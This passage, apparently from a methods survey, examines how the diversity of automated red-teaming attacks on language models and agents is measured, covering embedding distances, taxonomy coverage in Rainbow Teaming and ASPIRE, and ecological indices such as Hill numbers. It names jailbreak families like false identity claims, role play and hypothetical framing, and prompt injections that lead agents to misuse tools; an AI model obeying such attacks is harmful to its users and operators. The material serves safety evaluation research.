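Most of these papers use encoders trained to capture meaning, and the meaning of a short prompt is mostly its topic. The tester who asks a library assistant to reveal the endings of 100 novels claims to be the author each time, but many encoders would spread these messages out by plot, setting and character names. The other tester's crossword, letter and translation all concern the same novel, so they could easily be closer together despite using different techniques. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* warns that spreading attacks out in an embedding space does not necessarily produce a variety of attack styles or risk categories.

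Some encoders respond to writing style rather than topic. When Su and colleagues repeated their Wikipedia test with an encoder trained on writing style, the diversity measures could no longer detect differences in topic. But a style encoder may well separate a formal claim of authorship from a chatty one, even though both use the same attack technique.

Length can also raise or lower the score. Beutel and colleagues found that their attacker could easily raise its measured diversity by adding arbitrary text, so they penalised long attacks. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Chris Tava found that longer attacks were closer together. Among attacks from an untrained model, the average distance was 0.24 to 0.26 for the shortest third of pairs and 0.20 to 0.21 for the longest third. The correlation between a pair's distance and its average length was between −0.18 and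 −0.28. Padding an attack with unrelated text moves its embedding somewhere new, but two long attacks aimed at the same task probably share more content than two short ones.

Embedding distances can also miss differences between long texts. *PersonaTeaming*, *DiveR-CT* and *AutoRed* all use the encoder all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which by default ignores everything after the first 256 tokens, or roughly 200 English words. Two attacks with the same first 256 tokens get the same embedding, even if they differ completely after that.

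### Removing the goal

If the encoder mostly responds to what an attack is about, the simplest remedy is to measure distances only between attacks with the same goal, as *PLAGUE* and Tava do. This works when the attacker makes several attempts at each goal, but it can't score a set with one attack per goal.

Masking can handle that case. Before encoding the library messages, a program could replace every title and character name with the same placeholder, which would make the 100 claims of authorship almost identical. Masking works less well when the goal is spread through the whole text. Replacing a novel's title changes little in a message that retells half the plot, and an attack written in code or translated into Welsh may contain nothing for the program to match.

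Another option is to use an encoder that accepts an instruction along with the text, such as "represent how this message tries to persuade the assistant, ignoring its subject". The encoder may not follow the instruction, but a tester can check by collecting pairs of attacks with the same technique and different goals, and pairs with the same goal and different techniques. If the instruction works, the pairs that share a technique should be closer together than the pairs that share a goal. This check is also worth running on masked texts.

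Beutel and colleagues remove the goal from the embedding itself. Each goal in their system comes with an example attack. They embed the examples in a training batch and use a standard procedure, QR decomposition, to find a set of perpendicular directions that span them. With these directions as the columns of a matrix Q, the projection onto the goal subspace is

P = Q(QᵀQ)⁻¹Qᵀ

For an attack p with embedding φ(p), written as a row vector, the remainder is

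φ_style(p) = φ(p) − φ(p)P

They treat this remainder as the attack's style. The reward for a new attempt is one minus the highest cosine similarity between its remainder and that of any earlier attempt at the same goal. The columns of Q are perpendicular and have length 1, so QᵀQ is the identity matrix and P simplifies to QQᵀ.

A four-dimensional example shows the effect. Let the first two dimensions represent two goals and the last two represent two techniques. Take three attacks:

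- Goal 1 with technique 1: (0.8, 0, 0.6, 0)
- Goal 2 with technique 1: (0, 0.8, 0.6, 0)
- Goal 1 with technique 2: (0.8, 0, 0, 0.6)

The first two attacks use the same technique, but their cosine distance is 0.64. The first and third use different techniques, but their distance is only 0.36. Projection sets the first two dimensions to zero, which changes these distances to 0 and 1, so the two attacks that share a technique are now the closer pair, as they should be.

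Real embeddings don't separate goal from technique so neatly. The example attacks that define the goal subspace also have a style. One of them opens by addressing any AI reading the page, and if many examples share that opening, the projection probably removes some of the technique along with the goals. Each independent goal also removes one dimension. An embedding from all-MiniLM-L6-v2 has 384 dimensions, so 384 independent goals would leave no remainder.

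Cosine similarity also ignores how long the remainders are. If the projection removes nearly all of an attack's embedding, the little that's left counts as much as a large remainder would, even if it's mostly noise. This may partly explain why the same set of prompt injections scored 0.23 before projection and 0.78 after. The two scores aren't on the same scale, and neither measures how many techniques were present.

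### Three training runs with similar scores

Tava's November 2026 experiment tracked embedding distance while an attacker learned. The attacker was Qwen2.5-14B and the defender was Phi-4-mini, a smaller open model. Reinforcement learning rewarded the attacker only for success. After every two attacker updates, the defender learned to refuse some of the attacks that had worked. Each of the three runs used a different random seed and had 12 of these rounds, or 24 attacker updates.

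After each update, the attacker wrote eight attacks for each of 26 harmful requests that it hadn't trained on. For each request b, Tava calculated d_b, the mean pairwise cosine distance among the valid attacks. Retention after update u compares these distances with those of the untrained attacker:

retention(u) = Σ d_b(u) ÷ Σ d_b(0)

The sums cover the 25 requests that had at least two valid attacks both before and after training. A retention of 1 means that the attacks for each request are as spread out as they were before training.

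| After the last update | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retention | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Retention, matched for length | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Mean pairwise distance | 0.143 | 0.137 | 0.143 |
| Requests where the first attack succeeded | 73% | 58% | 81% |
| Attack length compared with the start | 1.89× | 1.16× | 2.07× |
| Near-duplicates (similarity above 0.95) | 21% | 19% | 13% |
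| Training successes using hypothetical framing | 79% | 63% | 32% |

All three attackers lost more than a third of their initial spread while becoming far more successful. At the start, the first attack succeeded for at most 4% of requests. Spread rose before it fell, reaching 1.41 times its initial value after one update in run 1 and 1.66 times after two updates in run 2, when most attacks still failed.

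Tava decided in advance to count diversity as reduced if the whole 95% confidence interval for retention was below 0.75 and the attacker was still effective. Fresh samples at the end of round 12 met this standard in every run, with retentions of 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63. None of the six earlier checks, after rounds 4 and 8, met it. Tava stopped training partly for budget reasons, but had already seen results that met the threshold, so the confidence intervals are somewhat optimistic. No run used a frozen defender, so the experiment can't show whether training the two models together caused the decline.

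Longer attacks account for some of the apparent loss of diversity. Long attacks tended to be closer together even before training, so an attacker that writes longer attacks will look less diverse. Tava therefore sorted the pairs of attacks into three bands by average length, compared distances within each band, and weighted the bands by their share of the untrained attacker's pairs. This raised the final retentions to 0.72, 0.67 and 0.71, removing about a fifth of the apparent loss.

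The correction is rough, since the top band has no upper limit. In runs 1 and 3, nearly all of the later pairs fell into that band, leaving only one band to compare. Run 2 is better evidence that length isn't the main cause, because its attacks got only 16% longer, yet it had the lowest retention of the three.

The runs differ most in the last row of the table. Hypothetical framing, which presents a request as fiction or a thought experiment, made up 79% of successes in run 1, and no other family of techniques exceeded 9%. In run 3 it made up 32%, contextual manipulation (building an innocent-looking scenario around the request) made up 30%, and two other families made up 19% and 17%. The retentions of 0.64 and 0.62 are nearly equal, so they don't show that the two attackers narrowed in different ways.

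The family shares and the retentions are computed from different attacks. The shares count successful attacks on the 96 training requests, while retention covers all valid attacks on the separate development requests, whether or not they succeeded. This mismatch doesn't explain the result, because the three runs look just as similar on the training attacks, where the final spread was 0.69, 0.66 and 0.66 of its initial value.

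The family labels also call for some caution because they come from the same encoder as the distances. Tava wrote a short description of each of seven families and assigned every successful attack to the family whose description was closest to it in embedding space. An attack that combined several techniques still got one label, and nobody checked the labels by hand. The labels are therefore not independent evidence of how varied the techniques were, but they do show that the embeddings contained a large difference between the runs that was not visible in the average distance.

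Holding the goal fixed may partly explain this. An attacker could use fiction for every attempt at one request and an innocent-looking scenario for every attempt at the next. The attacks on each request would then be close together, so retention would be low even though the successful attacks as a whole covered several families. This might have happened in Run 3, or the attacker might have mixed techniques within each request in a way that barely changed the embeddings. Reading a sample of the attacks would probably show which happened, but Tava has kept the texts private.

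## Counting categories of attack and failure

Tava's three attackers looked alike by average embedding distance, and the difference between them appeared only after Tava sorted the attacks into families. To measure taxonomy coverage, a tester also sorts attacks, giving each successful one a category from a fixed list. Coverage is the number of categories with at least one success divided by the number on the list.

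Wei and colleagues write this as a formula. For a test set A and a list of k categories,

coverage(A) = (1/k) × Σ 1[highest score in category j > τⱼ], summing over j

The bracket equals 1 if the best attack in category j scores above a threshold τⱼ, and 0 otherwise, so a second success in a category adds nothing. Set A from the introduction covers all five techniques, even though four of them appear only once. Set B is more balanced but covers only four of the five, or 80%. Average embedding distance ranked set B higher.

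### Grids of risks and styles

RainbowPlus and several other systems build on the grid in *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024), which crosses ten risk categories, such as criminal planning and self-harm, with ten attack styles, such as role play and misspellings. Each of the 100 cells holds one prompt. At each step, the program picks a stored prompt and a destination cell, favouring cells whose current prompts work badly. A language model rewrites the prompt to fit the destination cell's risk and style. A judge then compares the target's answers to the rewritten prompt and the cell's current prompt, and the program keeps the prompt that drew the less safe answer.

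After 2,000 steps, about 92% of the stored prompts drew unsafe answers from the Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, and 98% from Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. Because each cell holds exactly one prompt, this figure measures taxonomy coverage, although the paper calls it the attack success rate. It excludes the attempts that failed during those steps.

Coverage of this grid can rise while the prompts become more alike. The program normally rejects a rewritten prompt that shares too many words with its parent. When Samvelyan and colleagues removed this check, coverage rose from 92% to 99%, but self-BLEU rose from 0.42 to 0.79 and the compression ratio from 3.10 to 6.35. The categories overlap, so a prompt that works for any risk can fill many cells with small changes.

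*Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* enlarges the grid to 14 risks and 11 styles, or 154 cells. Its method rewards attackers for producing a successful prompt in a requested cell, rather than relying on embedding distance. Across three target models, it covered 96% to 98% of the cells. The next-best method, an attacker trained with GFlowNets that used embedding distance to keep prompts varied, covered 74% to 80%. This fits the paper's warning about embedding distance, but the new method also used four attackers and trained them on the kind of label that the paper then counted.

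"Coverage" in that paper also includes failed attacks, because a prompt fills a cell whether or not it works. Against Gemma-2-9B, ordinary benchmark prompts covered 12% of the grid, or about 18 cells. The paper's QD-Score, which is the sum of the judge's probabilities that the answers were unsafe, was only 2.2 for those prompts, an average of about 0.12 per filled cell. The new method scored 93.9 out of a possible 154, or about 61%, which is much lower than its 98% coverage.

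### ASPIRE's unique vulnerabilities

*ASPIRE* looks for prompt injections in agents that handle simulated bank accounts, mailboxes, code repositories and the like. It plans each test as a combination of a consequence (what goes wrong), a method (how the injected text misleads the agent) and an environment (where the text sits, such as a calendar entry). A language model then writes the injected text and an innocent user request that leads the agent to it. The test succeeds only if fixed rules confirm that the consequence happened and the record of the agent's actions links it to the injection. Each successful combination counts as one unique vulnerability, however often it succeeds.

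Two prompted language models choose the tests. The Explore expert looks for consequences that no test has yet produced. The Exploit expert takes a consequence that has already happened and tries to produce it again in a new environment or with a new method.

| Search | Successful tests | Unique vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 45.5% | 24 |
| Explore only | 40.0% | 81 |
| Both | 52.4% | 96 |

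Some of the gap between 24 and 81 comes from the design, because the Exploit-only search could use only the candidates found in an initial inspection of the agent.

The 96 vulnerabilities involved 43 consequences, six methods and 40 environments, which could form 10,320 combinations. Most of these would make no sense, such as draining a bank account through an agent that has no access to one, so the count of 96 has no obvious maximum. Elsewhere the paper counts 27 environments instead of 40, presumably because it groups some together.

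ASPIRE also reports two indices of how evenly the vulnerabilities are spread across categories. Normalised entropy is 1 when every category has the same number of vulnerabilities. The Gini–Simpson index is the chance that two vulnerabilities picked at random belong to different categories.

| Model running the search | Consequences: entropy | Consequences: Gini–Simpson | Methods: entropy | Methods: Gini–Simpson |
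|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 0.903 | 0.736 | 0.775 | 0.674 |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 0.874 | 0.709 | 0.765 | 0.665 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.770 | 0.623 | 0.794 | 0.680 |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | 0.593 | 0.475 | 0.768 | 0.663 |

The four models were about equally even in their use of methods, but Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite concentrated on far fewer consequences. However, the consequence figures can't refer to the list of 43 categories. With that many categories and an entropy of 0.903, the Gini–Simpson index would have to be at least 0.93, which is higher than the reported value. The reported pairs of entropy and Gini–Simpson values would all fit a list of five broad types, but the paper doesn't say how many categories it used.

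The choice of count also affects which defence looks best. ASPIRE attacked agents on two benchmarks, AgentDojo and AgentDyn, with and without three published defences.

| Defence | Success rate, AgentDojo | Success rate, AgentDyn | Unique vulnerabilities | Working methods | Action tools misused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.4% | 37.8% | 96 | 6 | 52 |
| Spotlighting | 45.9% | 36.3% | 89 | 6 | 58 |
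| MELON | 51.0% | 30.6% | 78 | 6 | 52 |
| PI-Guard | 42.0% | 29.8% | 84 | 6 | 50 |

PI-Guard has the lowest attack success rates, but MELON leaves the fewest unique vulnerabilities. None of the defences reduced the number of working attack methods. Spotlighting even appears to expose more of the tools that let an agent change something. Small differences here may be due to chance, since each search follows a different path.

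### What goes on the list

Lists can cover different things. Wei and colleagues use six categories of failure, such as data exfiltration and reward hacking (satisfying a metric without doing the task), while Damianakis and Psounis classify ways of constructing an injection. The library tester's 100 claims of authorship cover only one technique and one kind of failure, but they would score very well on a list of novels.

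When the list of categories is short, attackers soon cover all of it, and the count no longer distinguishes between them. In the comparison by Wei and colleagues, methods that found 18, 23 and 47 vulnerabilities each covered all six categories. The count was still useful in one experiment, where they dropped the requirement to cover the categories. Their system still found 44 vulnerabilities, and its diversity score fell only from 0.81 to 0.78, but all the vulnerabilities were in two categories.

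A longer list makes finer distinctions, but its results depend on where its author draws the boundaries between categories. Suppose two testers attack the library assistant. The first succeeds by claiming to be the author, the editor, a librarian and a teacher. The second succeeds by claiming to be the author, asking for a crossword and asking for a letter from the culprit's mother. One list has these six techniques plus translation and hypothetical questions. Another merges the four claims into "false identity", which reduces the first tester's count from four to one and leaves the second's at three.

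| List | First tester | Second tester |
|---|---|---|
| Eight categories | 4 of 8 (50%) | 3 of 8 (38%) |
| Five categories, with claims merged | 1 of 5 (20%) | 3 of 5 (60%) |

Merging the categories reverses the ranking, and splitting them again would restore it. If the assistant believes anything users say about themselves, one fix would stop all four claims from working, which is a good reason to merge them. If it has separate rules for staff and teachers, the longer list of categories is better. The tester may not know which is true until someone investigates the failures.

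The same problem arises with real benchmarks. Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026), in *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, extracted attacks from 932 papers and sorted them into 507 narrow types, which they call leaves. They placed the leaves in a grid of four attack targets and six techniques, then checked which cells HarmBench, InjecAgent and AgentDojo test. The three benchmarks cover six of the 24 cells, or 25%, but those cells hold about 80% of the leaves because researchers have studied them most.

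The 80% figure credits a benchmark with every leaf in a cell, including attacks it does not test. HarmBench uses 18 attack methods, which can match at most 18 leaves, or under 4% of the list. A report could therefore give the same benchmarks' coverage as 25% or 80%, or give a direct match of under 4% for the largest contributor.

Iyer and colleagues prefer the 25% figure because a cell with few leaves may be neglected rather than unimportant. That seems right, but they are wrong that splitting rows or columns can only lower the percentage. Four of the six covered cells are in the row for bypassing a model's safety training. If they split that row in two and HarmBench covered the same techniques in both halves, coverage would rise to 10 of 30 cells, or 33%.

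Categories on the same list can also differ greatly in breadth. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) sorts conversations from a human red-teaming challenge into seven families of attack, and one of them, impersonation and fictional scenarios, accounts for 51% of the conversations. In the list by Iyer and colleagues, one leaf for altered images contains 126 separate attacks. Taxonomy coverage counts that family and that leaf as one category each.

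### Assigning the labels

Many attacks fit more than one category. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* has a language model choose exactly one style for each prompt. Its instructions give "role play" as the correct label for an example that asks the target to act as the user's dead grandmother, although "emotional manipulation" is also on the list. Damianakis and Psounis cite earlier work in which the median hand-collected injection combined three techniques from two classes. Giving such an attack only one label leaves two of its techniques out of the count, while giving it every label that applies means a single attack can cover three categories.

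*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) deals with this by listing each attack's components and discounting attacks that share them. It ignores components that every attack in the pool has, then calculates the similarity of two attacks as the number of components they share divided by the number that appear in either. An attack combining role play with translation and another combining role play with a false identity share one component out of three, so their similarity is 1/3. For n equally weighted attacks, the effective number is n² divided by the sum of all the similarities, including each attack's similarity of 1 with itself. If these two are the only successes in the pool, they count as 4 ÷ (1 + 1 + 1/3 + 1/3), or 1.5 attacks.

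Labellers disagree more as categories get narrower. Iyer and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro classify attacks, then had Claude Opus 4.6 classify 200 of them. The two models agreed on the attacker's target for 94.5% of the 200 attacks but on the exact cell for only 80.5%. Human annotators chose the same cell for 86.1% of the 115 attacks that two of them labelled.

Rare labelling errors can greatly inflate coverage, because one mislabelled success is enough to fill an empty category. Suppose every attack in a set uses role play, and a labeller with 11 styles to choose from is wrong 1% of the time, with its errors spread evenly over the other ten. On average, 100 attacks will appear to cover about two styles, 1,000 about seven, and 10,000 all 11. Requiring several successes before counting a category as covered helps, but the required number has to grow with the size of the set.

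*Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* checked its labels by having a second model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, relabel the styles. The QD-Scores fell by 2% to 10% for the new method and 4% to 11% for GFlowNets, and the ranking stayed the same. This suggests the comparison doesn't depend on which model assigns the labels. But the paper doesn't report how many prompts received a different style label, and many changes could have cancelled out in the totals.

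Some labels record what the attacker was trying to do. *Rainbow Teaming* labels each prompt with the categories of the cell it was written for. Samvelyan and colleagues did this because a classifier might make mistakes, and because the rewriting model would produce too few prompts in some categories if it weren't assigned them. One of their two safety classifiers counted a success only if the answer matched the assigned risk, but nothing checked the style, so a prompt with no misspellings could still have filled the misspellings cell.

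*Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* ran the older method and had judges label the resulting prompts. By those labels, the prompts covered only 40% to 66% of the larger grid. The two papers used different grids, different starting prompts and mostly different targets, so inaccurate intended labels are only one possible explanation for the lower coverage.

ASPIRE mixes both kinds of label. Its rules verify the consequence, and the environment is known because the program put the text there. The method label, however, comes from the plan made before the test, and the main check that the text uses that method is an instruction to the model writing the injection to check its own work. When comparing attackers, it is safer to label every attack from its text by one procedure, as Damianakis and Psounis do, than to trust each attacker's own plan.

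### Categories derived from the attacks

A tester can also derive the categories from the attacks themselves. *Stand on The Shoulders of Giants* (2025) did this because its collection was too varied and complex to sort by hand. It grouped attacks by the difference in meaning between the bare request and the finished prompt, which should reduce the effect of the request's topic on the grouping.

Weaknesses in the encoder that produced the embeddings affect the clusters. If the encoder responds mostly to plot and setting, the 100 claims of authorship will form separate clusters for different kinds of novel, and the tester will count one technique as many categories. The number of clusters also depends on a setting such as the maximum distance within a cluster. Comparing two attackers requires pooling their attacks before clustering, because separate runs could produce different boundaries.

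Asking a language model whether two attacks are "the same" avoids choosing a distance, but its answers may not divide the attacks into groups. Suppose the library assistant receives three messages: in one the sender claims to be the author, in another the sender asks for a crossword, and in the third the sender does both. The model could reasonably match the combined message with each of the others but not match those two with each other. A program that keeps each message unless it matches one already kept would then count one category if the combined message came first and two if it came last.

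Some merging is necessary even with a list, because researchers give the same attack different names. Iyer and colleagues found 29 names for the widely used attack GCG. They merged duplicates using a program and more than 50 hand-made groups of names, which reduced 6,366 mentions of attacks to 2,521 distinct attacks.

ASPIRE's categories are also partly derived. Its Explore expert can add new consequences during the search if they aren't synonyms of existing ones, and the same model decides what counts as a synonym. A model that drew finer distinctions could report more unique vulnerabilities for the same agent behaviour.

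### Failures that nobody listed

A fixed list has no place for a failure that its author didn't think of. If the labeller must choose from the list, a new attack gets the nearest existing label and looks like a known attack. Samvelyan and colleagues acknowledge their fixed categories as a limitation. Iyer and colleagues estimate that about 18% of newly reported attacks add something to their taxonomy, so a list can go out of date quickly. They caution that their extraction may have missed some less familiar attacks.

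A "none of these" label at least shows how many attacks fit no other category. *Guarding the Guardrails* has a related label, "No Technique", for conversations that simply ask for something forbidden. Without it, a labeller would have to assign a technique to conversations that used none.

Iyer and colleagues defend lists as a way to make gaps measurable and comparable. They first checked three benchmarks against their grid, then added three more, which filled no new cells. None of the six covers any of the row for attacks that make a service slow, expensive or unavailable. Published attacks of this kind work, and one made models use up to 46 times as many tokens for reasoning.

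Counting categories seems useful because it can show that a benchmark lacks a whole kind of attack. The average distance between the benchmark's prompts could be high without revealing that gap. A list of categories can also include attacks that nobody has published. Iyer and colleagues added 106 leaf categories that had no example in the papers they reviewed, taking some from other security literature and deriving others by reasoning about what an attacker might try.

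The defence is stronger still when the list comes from the system under test. An agent's specification names all its tools, so nobody has to guess what belongs on the list. ASPIRE made agents misuse 52 of the 90 tools that could change something, which leaves 38 for a tester to examine. Thirty of those 38 are in AgentDyn's GitHub and shopping environments. ASPIRE attributes the gap to the long sequences of steps that such tools require. They may therefore be harder to misuse, or eight rounds of testing may have been too few.

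## Richness, evenness and Hill numbers

Taxonomy coverage counts a technique that succeeded once the same as one that succeeded 96 times. Ecologists face the same problem when they count species. A wood with 96 oaks and one each of four other trees has more species than a wood with 25 each of four, but most people would call the second more varied. Ecologists call the number of species richness and how equally the trees are divided among them evenness, and they have argued for decades about how to combine the two. Their formulas apply to a test set if we treat techniques as species and successes as trees.

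### The Shannon and Simpson indices

Let S be the number of techniques with at least one success, and let pᵢ be the share of successes that use technique i. Set A has one technique with a share of 0.96 and four with a share of 0.01 each. Set B has four techniques with a share of 0.25 each.

The Shannon index comes from information theory, where it measures how hard it is to guess the next symbol in a message:

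H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

In set A, the common technique contributes 0.96 × 0.041 = 0.039 and each rare one contributes 0.01 × 4.605 = 0.046, so H is 0.22. For set B, H is ln 4, or 1.39.

Simpson (1949), in *Measurement of Diversity*, proposed a measure of concentration instead:

λ = Σ pᵢ²

Simpson's index, λ, is the chance that two successes picked at random use the same technique. It is 0.92 for set A and 0.25 for set B. Because λ falls as diversity rises, papers usually report 1 − λ, the Gini–Simpson index, which is 0.08 for set A and 0.75 for set B. Mean pairwise embedding distance gave almost the same scores as the Gini–Simpson index because, when techniques are wholly distinct, it is the share of pairs whose techniques differ.

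Pielou's evenness index, from 1966, divides the Shannon index by the highest value it could take with S techniques:

J = H ÷ ln S

Set A has an evenness of 0.14 and set B has an evenness of 1. Some papers define S as the number of categories on their list instead of the number found in the test set. If the list had five techniques, set B's evenness would drop to 0.86 because one technique is missing.

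### Hurlbert's "nonconcept"

By 1971 ecologists were using the Shannon index, the Simpson index and several others. Hurlbert (1971), in *The Nonconcept of Species Diversity*, complained that "species diversity" had so many definitions that it now meant only "something to do with community structure". Any diversity index has to weight richness against evenness. Hurlbert argued that because nobody had defined diversity unambiguously, there was no objective way to choose the weights, and different indices could rank the same communities differently.

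Two more invented sets of 100 successes show how this happens.

| Set | Richness | Shannon | Gini–Simpson |
|---|---|---|---|
| One technique 50 times, 50 others once each | 51 | 2.65 | 0.745 |
| Five techniques, 20 times each | 5 | 1.61 | 0.800 |

The Shannon index favours the set with 51 techniques, while the Gini–Simpson index favours the set with five.

Hurlbert was especially critical of the Shannon index. Ecologists had justified it by comparing animals in a community to letters on a page, but nobody had explained what bits per individual meant for the animals. He thought better of the Gini–Simpson index because it has a literal meaning, the probability that two individuals meeting at random belong to different species. That probability matters to an insect looking for its host plant. Hurlbert wanted ecologists to choose a quantity that suited their question, such as this probability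 or the expected number of species in a random sample of fixed size, and to stop calling any of these quantities diversity.

This approach suits red teaming quite well. Two successes drawn at random from set A have an 8% chance of using different techniques. That is useful to know before assigning someone to read all 100, even if it has little to do with how many weaknesses the target has.

Hurlbert also warned against treating abundance as importance. The fungus that causes chestnut blight makes up very little of the forests of the eastern United States, yet it has a major influence on them. Similarly, a technique that succeeds only once might empty a bank account, but all the indices above would give it the same small weight as any other technique with one success.

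### One family of effective numbers

Two years after Hurlbert's paper, the ecologist Mark Hill showed that richness and the Shannon and Simpson indices belong to a single family. The Hill number of order q is

D(q) = (Σ pᵢ^q)^(1/(1 − q))

At q = 0, each technique present adds 1 to the sum, so the result is the richness. At q = 2, the result is 1/λ. The formula is undefined at q = 1 because its exponent divides by zero, but its value approaches e^H as q approaches 1, so ecologists use e^H for order 1.

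A Hill number is an average of the successes' rarities, where each success has a rarity of 1/pᵢ and q sets the type of average. In set A, 96 successes have a rarity of 1.04 and four have a rarity of 100. The Hill number of order 0 is the ordinary average of these rarities, which is 5. Order 1 is their geometric mean, 1.25, and order 2 is their harmonic mean, 1.08. A few very large values raise an ordinary average a lot and a harmonic mean hardly at all, so rare techniques count for less as q increases. As q goes to infinity, the Hill number approaches 1 divided by the largest share.

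| Measure | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| Hill number, order 0 (richness) | 5 | 4 |
| Hill number, order 0.5 | 1.90 | 4 |
| Hill number, order 1 | 1.25 | 4 |
| Hill number, order 2 | 1.08 | 4 |
| Hill number, infinite order | 1.04 | 4 |
| Shannon index | 0.22 | 1.39 |
| Gini–Simpson index | 0.08 | 0.75 |
| Pielou's evenness | 0.14 | 1.00 |

Set A ranks as more diverse than the other set only when q is below about 0.1. Someone who prefers set A for its extra technique therefore needs to use richness (q = 0) or a Hill number with q very close to 0.

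Jost (2006), in *Entropy and diversity*, argues that much of the confusion came from treating the Shannon and Gini–Simpson indices as diversities. Jost compares them to the radius of a sphere, which indicates the sphere's volume but gives badly wrong answers in an equation that needs the volume. The diversity corresponding to an index value is the number of equally common species that would produce that value. For D equally common species, the Shannon index is ln D and the Gini–Simpson index is 1 − 1/D. Solving for D gives e^H for a Shannon index of H and 1/λ for a Gini–Simpson index of 1 − λ, which are the Hill numbers of orders 1 and 2.

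Converting a diversity index to an effective number of species can change how large a difference looks. In one of Jost's examples, an ecologist measures a Shannon index of 4.5 before a treatment and 4.1 after it. That small-looking drop is a fall from 90 effective species to 60.

Hurlbert's objection still applies after the conversion. The set with 51 techniques has an effective number of 14.1 at order 1 and 3.9 at order 2, while the set with five equal techniques has 5 at both, so the first set is more diverse at order 1 and less diverse at order 2. But choosing q does make the weighting explicit. Jost regards order 1 as the natural centre of the family because it weights each species exactly by its frequency, without favouring common or rare ones. This argument is weaker for a test set, where the frequencies depend partly on what the attacker chose to try.

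### Doubling a test set

Suppose a second tester builds a set the same size as set B, split equally among four other techniques. Pooling the two sets gives eight equally common techniques, so it seems reasonable to say diversity has doubled. More generally, the replication principle holds that pooling equally diverse groups of the same size, with no species in common, should multiply diversity by the number of groups.

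Hill numbers of every order satisfy this principle when the groups have the same pattern of shares. Pooling two such groups halves every share and doubles the number of terms, so the sum Σ pᵢ^q becomes 2 × (1/2)^q = 2^(1 − q) times as large. Raising this factor to the power 1/(1 − q) gives 2, so the Hill number doubles.

The Gini–Simpson index doesn't double when the number of equally common categories does, because it levels off as categories are added, as mean pairwise distance does. Ten equally common categories score 0.90 and twenty score 0.95, a rise of under 6%. Pooling set B with its counterpart raises the index by a sixth, from 0.75 to 0.875, while pooling set A with its counterpart raises it almost sevenfold, from 0.08 to 0.54. The size of a gain in this index therefore depends heavily on the starting value.

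Hurlbert had already noticed the flattening, with values of 0.50, 0.90 and 0.99 for 2, 10 and 100 equally common species, and didn't consider it a fault. When animals meet at random, going from 10 species to 100 adds few encounters between different species, because nearly all encounters are already of that kind. The value is correct as a probability, but it is a mistake to read a 6% rise in it as a 6% gain in diversity.

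Jost shows that raw Shannon and Gini–Simpson values can make two communities with no species in common look similar. A popular similarity measure divides the average of the two communities' index values by the index for both communities pooled. Jost's example compares 50 equally common bird species in Costa Rica with 50 different ones in Indonesia. With richness, the measure gives 0.5, the correct minimum for two communities that share nothing. With the Shannon index it gives 0.85, and with the Gini–Simpson index 0.99, close to the value of 1 for identical communities. Converting the indices to effective numbers first gives 0.5 in all three cases.

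The error also occurs with real data. For 11,696 butterflies from a South American rainforest, the Gini–Simpson version gave a similarity of 95% between the canopy and the understorey, although most species strongly preferred one or the other. The corrected figure was 59%, where 50% would mean no overlap. A developer who compared two attackers with the uncorrected measure could easily conclude that the second was redundant when it had found mostly different techniques.

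### Ruby Teaming's gains

Toh, Bhardwaj and Poria (2024), in *Ruby Teaming*, added a memory of past prompts and feedback to Rainbow Teaming. Their grid had 11 risks and 10 styles, and the target was Llama 2-chat 7B. The share of stored prompts that succeeded rose from 54% to 74%. Toh and colleagues also report that diversity across the risk categories improved by 6% on "Shannon's Evenness Index" (Pielou's index) and 3% on "Simpson's Diversity Index" (the Gini–Simpson index).

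These percentages are differences in index points, from 0.89 to 0.95 and from 0.87 to 0.90. The paper gives each category's success rate, and every category has ten prompts, so a reader can recover the counts and calculate Hill numbers. Rainbow had 59 successes and Ruby had 81.

| Measure, by risk category | Rainbow | Ruby | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Categories with a success | 9 | 10 | +11% |
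| Hill number, order 1 | 8.5 | 9.8 | +15% |
| Hill number, order 2 | 8.1 | 9.6 | +19% |
| Hill number, infinite order | 6.6 | 8.1 | +24% |

Ruby scores higher than Rainbow at every order in the table, and its relative gains are larger than the reported percentages suggest. But most of this advantage may come from counting its higher success rate a second time. A category can hold at most ten successes, so Ruby's 81 must cover at least nine categories. Even the most uneven distribution, with eight full categories and one success in a ninth, would have a Gini–Simpson index of 0.878, so Ruby was bound to beat Rainbow's 0.877. The same distribution would score 0.88 on Pielou's index, only slightly below Rainbow's 0.89.

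The evenness figure also partly reflects richness. Toh and colleagues divide by ln 11, where 11 is the number of categories on the full list, so an empty category lowers the score. Dividing instead by the log of the number of categories each method filled gives 0.97 for Rainbow and 0.99 for Ruby. Much of the reported gain in evenness came from one category, specialised advice, where successes rose from none to seven. The success rates by category show this directly and are probably the most informative diversity result in the paper.

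The paper calculates both indices over risks, so none of these figures measures variety of technique. An archive in which every success used role play could score just as well.

### Separating evenness from richness

Pielou's index doesn't quite remove the effect of richness, although it is meant to do so by dividing by the maximum for the number of species present. If ten attackers each produce a copy of set A, using five techniques that no other attacker uses, the pooled set has 50 techniques, of which 40 still supply only 4% of the successes. Yet Pielou's index rises from 0.14 to 0.65. With more and more copies it would approach 1, as Chisholm (2026) points out in *The Usefulness of Evenness*.

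Chisholm recommends choosing an evenness index by four conditions that economists use for measures of income inequality:

- The order in which someone lists the species should not matter.
- Copying the whole community, with new species in the same proportions, should leave evenness unchanged.
- Only relative abundances should count, so multiplying every count by ten changes nothing.
- Moving individuals from a commoner species to a rarer one should raise evenness.

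The order-1 Hill number divided by richness meets all four. Set A scores 1.25 ÷ 5 = 0.25, and the pool of ten copies also scores 0.25. However, the lowest possible score depends on richness. With five techniques the index can't fall below 0.2, so 0.25 is close to the minimum, but with 50 techniques it could fall to almost 0.02.

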